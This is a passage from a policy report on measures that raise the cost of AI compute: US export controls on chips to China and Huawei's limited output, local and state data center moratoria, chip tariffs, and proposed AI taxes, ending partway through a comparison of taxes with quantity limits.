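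Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long but uneven trend toward tighter rules. The table below also draws on Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, on BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), and on Epoch AI for memory.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
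| November 2023 | License needed to supply Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies | Looser |
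| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centers | Tighter |

The January 2026 change came after President Trump held a summit with Xi Jinping and then said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required chips to score below 21,000, which ruled out the Blackwell generation. BIS was trying to help Nvidia sell to China without making compute scarcer at home. Exporters had to certify that their sales would not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American customers. They could send China no more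 than half as many chips as they had shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples first.

The US government also collected a 25% tariff on the chips, which passed through the United States for that purpose, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). How much of the tariff Chinese buyers paid depends on whether Nvidia raised its price or accepted a smaller margin. Nvidia sold them $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending October 25, so a 25% tariff would have been about $600 million. In November the company said it had stopped these shipments, but its interim chief executive did not explain why.

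That same week BIS closed a large gap that had let Chinese companies rent the best chips in other countries, even though they could not import them. Exporters now need a license if they know a data center will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s. Data centers already providing that much have 90 days to get one. BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

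### What Chinese buyers get for their money

Gray-market prices would be the most direct measure of what the controls cost a Chinese buyer, but smugglers have good reason to keep them secret. It is easier to compare what a dollar buys from Nvidia and from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's B300 with Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT.

| | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
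|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Peak speed per dollar | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A dollar buys 3.4 times as much peak speed from Nvidia as from Huawei. That is about three years of progress at the 49% yearly improvement that Epoch AI measured for AI chips generally. But the Huawei price is an assumption. If the chip actually sold for $10,000, Nvidia's advantage would shrink to 1.7 times.

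The gap also depends on the task. A chip has to reread a model's parameters from memory for each word of an answer, so memory bandwidth often matters more than processing speed, and the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Processing speed matters more when a chip handles a long prompt. Huawei's chip probably does worse in practice than the table suggests, because its software is less mature and leaves more of the hardware idle.

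Huawei's systems also use more electricity. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, found that a system of 384 older Ascend 910C chips needed 2.6 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computation. Electricity makes up only 7% of the yearly cost of an American data center in Epoch AI's model, so using 2.6 times as much would add about 11% to that cost. The extra cooling and building required could add another 26%. Electricity has become much cheaper in some Chinese regions, at $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025 compared with a national average of about $91 in 2022 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*).

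The controls on chipmaking equipment cause much of this inefficiency. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. SMIC can print finer features by exposing each layer several times on its older machines, but that slows production and raises costs. Huawei's 910C uses about 60% more silicon than an H100 and is slower, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress*.

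Epoch AI expects the gap in peak speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027, and expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Chinese compute is still improving, since Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations. So the equipment controls have slowed the fall in China's costs without reversing it. If the controls were lifted, their effect would continue while SMIC installed new machines and learned to use them, whereas a ban on selling chips can end as soon as BIS changes its licensing policy.

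### How little Huawei can make

For many Chinese buyers, the number of chips available is a bigger problem than their quality. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. In peak speed, Huawei's chips would match about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei would supply less than 4% as much compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the figure is only 6%.

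Memory is the immediate limit on China's AI chip production. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. Half of Huawei's chips this year will use a slower type of memory, and about a third will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on that alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

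Satellite images of a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, show the result at one site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that the campus has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% (3% to 12% across the interval) of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They based the estimate on how much power the computers could draw, judging by the size and number of cooling units on each roof, and on which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. Only two of the other Chinese sites they found are likely to match or exceed Horinger's capacity.

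Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. This figure is weak evidence of Chinese prices, however, because it seems to be based on American construction costs. It works out to about $38 million per megawatt, the same as in Epoch AI's model of an American data center.

China has plenty of buildings and power. It has over 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

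### Chinese chips, efficient models and rented compute

Huawei makes up for weak chips partly by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips, while Huawei planned to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026. Distant chips in such a large system communicate more slowly, so the system works well only if programmers can keep most of the traffic between nearby chips.

Software has been a serious obstacle. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese chips have made progress since. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they already run popular models and are starting to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips,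 a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

Scarce chips also give Chinese developers a strong reason to use less computation. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, consists of many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token, so it needs far less computation than a conventional model of the same size. This design also suits Huawei's large systems, because the experts can be spread over many weak chips.

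Efficient methods help China get more from each chip, but they do less to close the gap with the United States. DeepSeek publishes its models and many of its methods, so American developers can use them too, on better hardware. American companies also have good reasons to look for such savings, so it's hard to know how much of China's efficiency the controls caused.

Renting chips abroad may have weakened the controls most. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Chinese companies will have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's output for the year, but it is uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. It adds that these customers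 could rent unlimited numbers of even Blackwell chips, which they could not legally import. A company that rented this way might have paid little more than an American one. The 2027 forecast could be much too high because it predates the November rule.

Smuggling matters too, though its scale is harder to establish. American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that smuggled memory could supply about 80,000 Ascend chips in 2026, or 5% of Huawei's production. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled memory as Chinese factories could provide in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

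### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

China's shortage of compute is the best evidence that the controls worked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures broadly support this, since 3 million H200s have more than three times the combined peak speed of all the chips Huawei will make this year. The Council seems to overstate Huawei's lag, though, when it claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave the company below half of Nvidia's output. A hundredfold increase on Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would bring Huawei close to what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

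The shortage has affected Chinese companies. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that in January 2026 some Chinese technology leaders played down expectations that China would soon overtake the United States in AI.

Opponents of the controls can cite the progress of China's AI models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American capabilities that year. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier in 2026, citing the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. But RAND argued that benchmark scores miss the main American advantage, which is having enough chips to use AI throughout the economy. Everlyn and colleagues also report that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, which suggests that China can at least serve that many people, though it doesn't show how much computation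 each of them gets.

Another objection is that the controls are building up a competitor. Investment in memory is evidence for this. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devoted about 5,000 silicon wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and a forecast used by Epoch AI puts the figure at 100,000 in 2028. A Huawei executive's claim in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the restrictions, reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, is weaker evidence, because Huawei has an interest in saying so and production figures contradict it. Chinese developers who must work with Huawei's Ascend chips also find faults in its software and help fix them, which they would do less if they could buy from Nvidia.

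Some of this would have happened without the controls. China had been developing its own chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, for years before the 2022 controls. But Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it. This supports both sides of the argument, because without the controls Huawei would have had fewer customers, and developers who now use its chips would have had better ones.

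The controls have very likely greatly reduced the compute available in China, but slowed the progress of its AI models much less. They have probably also sped up the growth of a Chinese supply chain, but one that will stay small for years. Even if Chinese memory production expands about eighteenfold between 2026 and 2030, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be only 12–18% of what Nvidia will make in 2028.

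### What made the controls possible and what weakened them

The United States could restrict China's access to AI chips because few companies make the essential products, and almost all of them are American or based in allied countries. Nvidia designs the leading chips and TSMC makes them, while Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea supply much of the memory. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. American law covers many foreign-made products, but in practice the policy also needs other governments to cooperate. They do so only partly, and some senators want to force the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

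It also helped that the main buyers who lost out were foreign. If anything, American AI companies gained, because chips that Nvidia couldn't sell to China were available to other buyers. A government that wanted to make frontier compute more expensive for everyone would have no such winners, and would raise costs for some of its own largest companies.

The chip industry still had reasons to object. Nvidia's sales of the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, when its total revenue from data-center computing was $33.8 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before BIS eased the rules on the H200. Losing sales in China matters less to chipmakers when customers elsewhere are short of chips, as they were for much of 2026, so the industry could push harder for looser rules if demand weakens.

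Diplomacy has also interfered with the controls. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Commerce may have waited to avoid upsetting relations with China. At about the same time, BIS (2026) announced its rule on remote access and said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

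These policy changes also give Chinese companies a reason to keep supporting domestic suppliers even when the rules are loose, because a company that can buy H200s this year cannot be sure of buying them next year. In September 2026, in the same quarter that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not make enough for Chinese customers, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

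## Restrictions on building and powering data centers

Export controls limit who can buy AI chips, and newer restrictions limit where American companies can put the chips they buy. A large data center is the part of AI compute most like a nuclear plant, because it is a big construction project on a fixed site and needs permits, a grid connection and local consent. But a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), while the Vogtle 3 reactor took more than ten years.

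### Pauses and bans

More than 100 local governments have banned or restricted data centers, according to *Data Center Legislation* (2026) by McGuireWoods, a law firm that advises developers. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction.

State legislatures have found moratoriums harder to enact. Legislators in 15 states introduced moratorium bills in the 2025–26 sessions, according to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature. Maine, Vermont and New York passed theirs, but the governors of Maine and Vermont vetoed them, and New York's bill had not yet reached the governor in early December.

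| Place | Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | No approvals above 20 megawatts until November 2027 | Vetoed in April, override failed |
| Vermont | Statewide moratorium | Vetoed, override failed |
| New York | Governor's order pausing state permits for the largest data centers | In force since July, for up to a year |
| New York | Bill with a one-year pause above 20 megawatts and other rules | Passed in June, awaiting the governor |
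| Texas | Pause on new grid connections during an audit | Began in August, audit due by December |
| Texas | Pause on environmental permits | Ended in November |
| Baltimore County, Maryland | Pause on permits | Ends by the close of 2026 |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | 12-month pause on approvals | Passed in November |
| Monterey Park, California | Permanent ban | Approved by 88% of voters in June |
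| United States | National moratorium | Introduced in March, not law |

Maine's governor supported a pause in principle but objected that the bill made no exception for a $550 million local project. Vermont's governor thought existing rules were enough, ION Analytics reports. New York's governor acted by executive order instead, but some of the state's lawmakers say her order does not go far enough (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

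Texas shows how quickly a pause can end. In August, Governor Greg Abbott halted new grid connections until officials had audited up to 300 projects, most of them data centers (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). The grid operator aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). Abbott had also paused environmental permits, but regulators were reviewing them again by mid-November (AP, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

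The Loudoun pause may matter more than most statewide bills because the county has over 250 data centers (WTOP, *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes*, 2026). The pause covers electrical substations as well as data centers (Cornfield, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, 2026). Neighboring Prince William County ended automatic approvals in September, and some Virginia lawmakers want statewide moratoria.

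Most of these measures last about a year, whereas the halt in American nuclear construction lasted decades, and builders lost their suppliers and skilled workers during it. A data center contractor who can't work in Loudoun for a year can work in Georgia instead.

The federal bill would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reports that the moratorium would continue until the country had comprehensive AI safety laws and broad labor protections. The bill also appears to be the one that S&P Global (2026) describes as banning AI chip exports to countries without similar protections. Such a ban would make it harder for companies to avoid the moratorium by building abroad.

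### Paying for power and losing tax breaks

Rules about money have passed more easily than moratoria. By Bernard's count, states had adopted 47 measures on data centers in their 2026 sessions by the end of July. Sixteen of these imposed new regulations and nine cut existing incentives. Only 11% of the bills introduced in those sessions offered new or larger incentives, compared with 32% in Bernard's review a year earlier.

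By McGuireWoods' count, at least eight states have laws to stop utilities from charging other customers for the power plants and lines that data centers need. Oklahoma, for example, now requires separate rates for large data centers. The idea has support from both parties. In July a House committee unanimously approved a federal version, and in March President Trump signed a voluntary pledge under which large operators promise to build, bring or buy all the energy they use.

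Pennsylvania's order, signed in August, combines several kinds of restriction. Developers of projects above 25 megawatts must pay the full capital cost of the generation and grid upgrades they require. By 2027, they must also get 10% of their power from clean sources that can run on demand, rising to 32% by 2035. Builders can plan for the increase because the schedule is published. Although the order contains no ban, the state will not issue any permit until local governments have approved the project. McGuireWoods thinks this gives communities a veto.

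At least twelve states have frozen tax incentives for data centers. Arizona stopped granting new ones for three years, and Illinois and Ohio have paused theirs. Virginia has introduced a tax on the electricity that data centers use.

### Canceled and delayed projects

Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, reports in *Q1 2026* that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. Two other trackers, Relae and Heatmap Pro, count only cancellations. Relae's figures appear in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), and Heatmap Pro's appear in Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

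| Period in 2026 | Tracker | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September | Relae | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |
| July–September | Heatmap | Canceled | Not given | About $130 billion |
| January–September | Heatmap | Canceled | Not given | At least $260 billion |

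Relae counted only seven cancellations in the same quarter of 2025. Heatmap's total for that quarter of 2026 is twice Relae's, which suggests that the two define or find cancellations differently. Even Heatmap's figure is probably an undercount, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Heatmap found that developers canceled about half of the projects that met local opposition this year, and that roughly $1 trillion of investment now faces such opposition.

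At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $260 billion would pay for about 7 gigawatts of data centers, including servers. If developers left servers out of the figures they announced, the lost capacity is larger.

These totals don't measure how much less compute the country will have. Some projects might have failed anyway, and some developers will build elsewhere. The largest technology companies still expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI this year, according to Heatmap. Bernard doubts that studies, modest regulations and smaller tax breaks will slow them much.

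### Shortages of electrical equipment

Many data centers would be late even without new restrictions. In February, the research firm Sightline Climate found 140 projects, with 16 gigawatts of demand, due to open in 2026 and expected 30–50% of them to be delayed, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). Up to 11 gigawatts had been announced but showed no sign of construction. Sightline blamed limited power and shortages of grid equipment as well as local opposition, so its estimate doesn't isolate the effect of regulation.

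Transformers, which lower the high voltage of electricity from transmission lines, are one bottleneck. Buyers of large ones wait 128 to 144 weeks, according to Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. Switchgear, which controls and protects the circuits, takes 45 to 80 weeks. These are one vendor's figures, but if they are roughly right, a large transformer takes longer to arrive than the data center takes to build.

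Such waits can hide the effect of a moratorium. A developer who has to wait two and a half years for a transformer loses little time to a one-year pause on permits, as long as it orders the transformer during the pause. If it won't order before it has a permit, the two delays add up. A pause would also delay projects more if manufacturers expanded and the equipment shortage ended.

### How restrictions raise the cost of compute

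Waiting is expensive only if a company has already bought things it cannot use. In Epoch AI's model, the building and cooling of a one-gigawatt data center cost $1.39 billion a year, so leaving the finished building empty for a year would waste that much. Spread over the building's life at Epoch AI's rate of 13 cents a year per dollar, the loss would add about $0.18 billion, or 2%, to the data center's yearly cost of $8.5 billion. If the servers and networking were already installed, leaving them idle too would waste another $6.2 billion, which would add about 17% when spread over their shorter life.

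Most of the new restrictions apply long before anyone installs a server. A nuclear utility whose plant was delayed had already paid for much of it, but a data center developer waiting for a permit has spent little and can buy newer chips when the wait ends. After a one-year wait, those chips offer about 49% more computation per dollar. The developer loses a year of use, but its later computation may be cheaper.

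Redesign costs more when rules change after approval. In September, Loudoun's supervisors considered ending the exemption that lets 23 planned data centers proceed under older rules, then delayed the vote (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*). This is the closest the current restrictions have come to a backfit, though changing a plan on paper is still much cheaper than tearing out finished pipes. Pennsylvania also removed every data center from its fast-track permit program, including those it had already admitted.

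On-site generation and grid upgrades also add costs. If a developer had to spend an extra $3 billion on power plants and lines for a one-gigawatt site, then at 13 cents a year per dollar, this would add $0.39 billion a year, or about 5% of the yearly cost of compute. Some of that would replace spending on grid electricity.

Losing a tax exemption could cost almost as much, because some exemptions cover the computing equipment. Servers and networking make up 73% of the yearly cost, so a 6% sales tax on them would raise the total by about 4%. The company would pay the tax again each time it replaced its chips.

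Moving a project to another site requires new studies, new permits and a new place in line for a grid connection. The main loss is time, since land is a tiny part of the total cost.

Even a large increase in all building and power costs would have a limited effect. These costs make up 23% of the yearly cost of compute, so if regulation doubled them, computation that costs $100 today would cost $123. If the whole cost then fell as fast as chips improve, it would be back at $100 in about six months. It could take longer, because better chips don't make concrete or electricity cheaper. If only servers and networking became cheaper, it would take about a year. The actual time would probably be in between, since newer chips also do more computation with the same power and floor space.

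That limit applies to rules that make building more expensive. A rule that prevents building can raise prices much further, because chips are useless without a powered building. Customers would then compete for existing capacity, and its owners would charge more for it. There is little spare capacity to soften the effect. In the main American markets, only 1.4% of data center space was vacant in the first half of 2026, despite record construction, according to the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026).

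### Why people support or oppose the restrictions

Most supporters of restrictions are worried about their own communities. In a Gallup poll cited by McGuireWoods, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers where they live. One resident quoted by Fortune (2026) complained that utility customers, rather than the developer, pay for new infrastructure. The Rockefeller Institute lists water use, noise and air pollution as other common concerns. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later.

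Concern about AI itself motivates some local activists, but Bernard found it almost entirely absent from state bills. The federal moratorium is the clear exception, because its end depends on AI safety laws. The motive affects how long restrictions would last. A state that wants lower electricity bills can lift its pause once data centers pay for their own power, but someone who wants to slow AI would have no reason to support lifting it then.

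Opponents of these restrictions argue that the country would be giving up a valuable technology. *The axis of US decline*, from the pro-growth newsletter fasterplease, calls fears about electricity and water mostly unfounded. It also suggests that some activists see data centers as a way to attack nuclear power, since AI companies are paying for new reactors. Its evidence for that motive is thin. It cites the Sierra Club's opposition to nuclear power and many concerns about data centers, but the Sierra Club did not sign the letter in which about 200 other groups demanded a halt to new data centers.

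After New York's order, AI advocates worried that Democrats elsewhere would add their own restrictions (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). In December, Washington's governor backed tighter data center rules, but not the moratorium that environmental justice groups wanted (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

### Whether projects move elsewhere

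Another objection is that local restrictions only move data centers elsewhere. Data centers can move more easily than power plants, because a company can train a model in one state and sell access to it everywhere.

The evidence of relocation so far is only suggestive. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in data center construction in the first half of 2026, Vincent reports, and Introl expects Texas to become the world's largest market by 2030. But Atlanta took the lead before Loudoun's pause, and power shortages in Virginia could explain it just as well. Amazon dropped a contested project in Loudoun in October (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*), but the withdrawal doesn't show whether the same capacity will open elsewhere. The trackers count cancellations but don't record what developers do next.

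Companies gain less from moving data centers as more places adopt restrictions. Texas was an obvious alternative to Virginia until Texas paused grid connections. Companies could also build abroad, and the export rules of November 2026 exempt American-owned buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. Only a national moratorium would stop moves between states, and it would have to be combined with something like the chip export ban to discourage moves overseas.

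The Trump administration has instead encouraged construction. In July 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers, and he has since said that communities opposing them "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). But faster federal permits do little about local refusals. Of the 16 projects that Relae counted as canceled in the third quarter, local governments formally rejected seven and stopped four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

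## Taxes, tariffs and production limits on chips

A government that wanted to make AI compute more expensive could tax chips or limit their production. A tax can take effect in a day, without the delays and redesigns that drove up nuclear costs. Whether its effect lasts depends on its design, because chips keep improving.

### American chip tariffs

On January 15, 2026, the United States began charging a 25% tariff on a narrow range of advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. President Trump imposed it to get more chips made at home, since the country fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs, according to his proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). The tariff applies only to chips within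 certain ranges of speed and memory bandwidth, as Stan (2026) explains in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. Supply Chain Dive reports that the main examples are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

Few American AI companies have to pay the tariff. The proclamation exempts chips for US data centers, research, startups, repairs, public agencies and most consumer and industrial uses. Companies imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and paid almost no tariff on them (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). The tariff did apply to the H200s that passed through the United States on their way to China. The proclamation rules out the refunds that importers can often claim when they re-export goods.

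The exemption may not last. The proclamation describes a second phase with broader tariffs and discounts for companies that invest in American chipmaking. In August the administration was considering tariffs on servers, laptops and game consoles, and might drop the data center exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said companies committed to manufacturing in the United States would not have to pay the tariffs (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). The exemption was still under review in October.

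A separate set of tariffs would mostly spare AI hardware too. On November 25 the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs on 14 economies that it accuses of building too much manufacturing capacity. The ceiling would be 15% for Taiwan and South Korea and 20% for most Chinese goods (Newsroom America, 2026, *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies*). The draft for Taiwan exempts servers, processors, memory and networking equipment, but not power supplies, batteries, fans or heat exchangers shipped separately (羅, 2026, *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*). Even a 15% tariff on everything in a data center's building and cooling systems would add about 2.5% to the yearly cost of compute. None of these tariffs is in effect, and the public can comment until January 5, 2027.

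There is no evidence so far that tariffs have raised the price of AI servers, and the exemption makes such an effect unlikely while it is in place. Imported servers have become more expensive. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) reports that the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell 24% in the year to August while their value more than doubled. Costlier memory and more powerful machines can explain much of the price increase.

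CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, also estimates that, without the exemption, a 25% tariff on chips and servers would act as a 15.6% tax on data center construction and put about $900 billion of planned investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. The 15.6% is plausible because computing equipment makes up nearly two-thirds of construction spending. The investment figure is less certain. CCIA's estimate of the yearly loss doubled from $90 billion in June to $180 billion in October, partly because companies had raised their spending plans. CCIA's members would also benefit from keeping the exemption.

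### Proposals to tax AI

Several members of Congress want to tax AI more directly. All of these taxes are still proposals.

| Supporters | What they would tax | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Ron Wyden (October 2026) | Data centers, which would also lose some tax breaks | A larger contribution from data centers, alongside aid for displaced workers |
| Senator Mark Kelly (September 2026) | "Computational processing" | An "AI Horizon Fund" to address job losses |
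| Sponsors of a token tax bill (reported in September 2026) | AI tokens | Jobs in construction, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren and other progressives (June 2026) | Various, including tokens and data centers' energy use | Sharing the wealth from the AI boom |

The descriptions come from *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (Bramwell, 2026), *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Roll Call, 2026), *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), and *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (Roll Call, 2026).

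None of these supporters gives slowing AI as the main purpose. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) comes closer, listing discouraging speculative investment and checking companies' power among the possible aims. The purpose affects how high the tax should be. A government that wants revenue will avoid a rate that drives AI companies away, because it needs them to keep buying compute. If the aim is to slow AI, the government would be satisfied with a tax that raised little money because companies bought much less compute.

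The effect of a tax also depends on what it applies to. A tax on tokens sold to customers would not cover the computation that developers use to train models, unless the law also counted their internal use. Kelly's bill measures processing in units of 10 kilobytes of data, which Leahey (2026) calls an odd choice. Ten kilobytes is a few pages of text, and a large model does far more computation on those pages than a small one, yet both could owe the same tax.

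### Why the tax would have to keep rising

A 25% tariff that buyers paid in full would raise chip prices by 25% once. With price-performance improving by 49% a year, a dollar would buy as much computation as before within about seven months. A fixed-percentage tariff of any size makes computation more expensive but doesn't change how fast its cost falls.

A government would have to raise the tax every year to hold the price of computation constant. After t years, the untaxed price is the original price divided by 1.49^t, so the required tax rate is 1.49^t − 1. The table shows this for computation that costs $100 today.

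| Years from now | Untaxed price | Tax needed to keep the price at $100 | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $67 | $33 | 49% |
| 2 | $45 | $55 | 122% |
| 3 | $30 | $70 | 231% |
| 4 | $20 | $80 | 393% |
| 5 | $14 | $86 | 634% |

By the fifth year the taxed price is about 7.3 times the untaxed price, and 86% of what buyers pay goes to the government. The tax rate needed that year depends heavily on how fast chips improve. It runs from about 365% to 1,160% over Epoch AI's uncertainty range of 36% to 66% improvement a year. The tax might lower the required rate somewhat by slowing that improvement, since customers would buy fewer chips and manufacturers would gain experience more slowly.

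The dollar amounts rise much less than the percentages and can never exceed $100. A flat charge for each unit of computation would therefore work better than a percentage. If the government adds $100 to computation that costs $100, buyers pay $200 at first and about $114 after five years. With a 100% tax, they would also pay $200 at first, but only about $27 after five years. The price can never fall below the flat charge, and legislators would not have to keep raising the charge. They would have to define a unit of computation, but export controls already do something similar by measuring a chip's total processing performance.

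Even with such a tax, algorithmic progress would keep making AI itself cheaper.

### Fixing the price or fixing the quantity

Instead of taxing compute, a government could limit how much of it companies may produce or use. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If regulators knew exactly how buyers would respond, a tax and a limit could achieve the same result. In practice they have to guess, so they can't be sure how much compute would be produced or used under a tax, or what it would cost under a limit.

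Suppose companies buy 100 million chip-hours at $2 each, and regulators expect them to buy 60 million at $4. To raise the price to $4, regulators could impose a $2 tax or a limit of 60 million hours. If a better AI model then doubles demand at every price, companies buy 120 million hours under the tax, more than before the regulation. Under the limit, they still buy 60 million, but the price rises well above $4.

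Weitzman worked out which mistake is worse. Let q be the amount by which a policy reduces the use of compute. Each further reduction brings some benefit, such as greater safety, and some cost, such as lost research. The advantage of a tax over a limit is approximately

Δ = σ² × (C″ − |B″|) ÷ (2·C″²)

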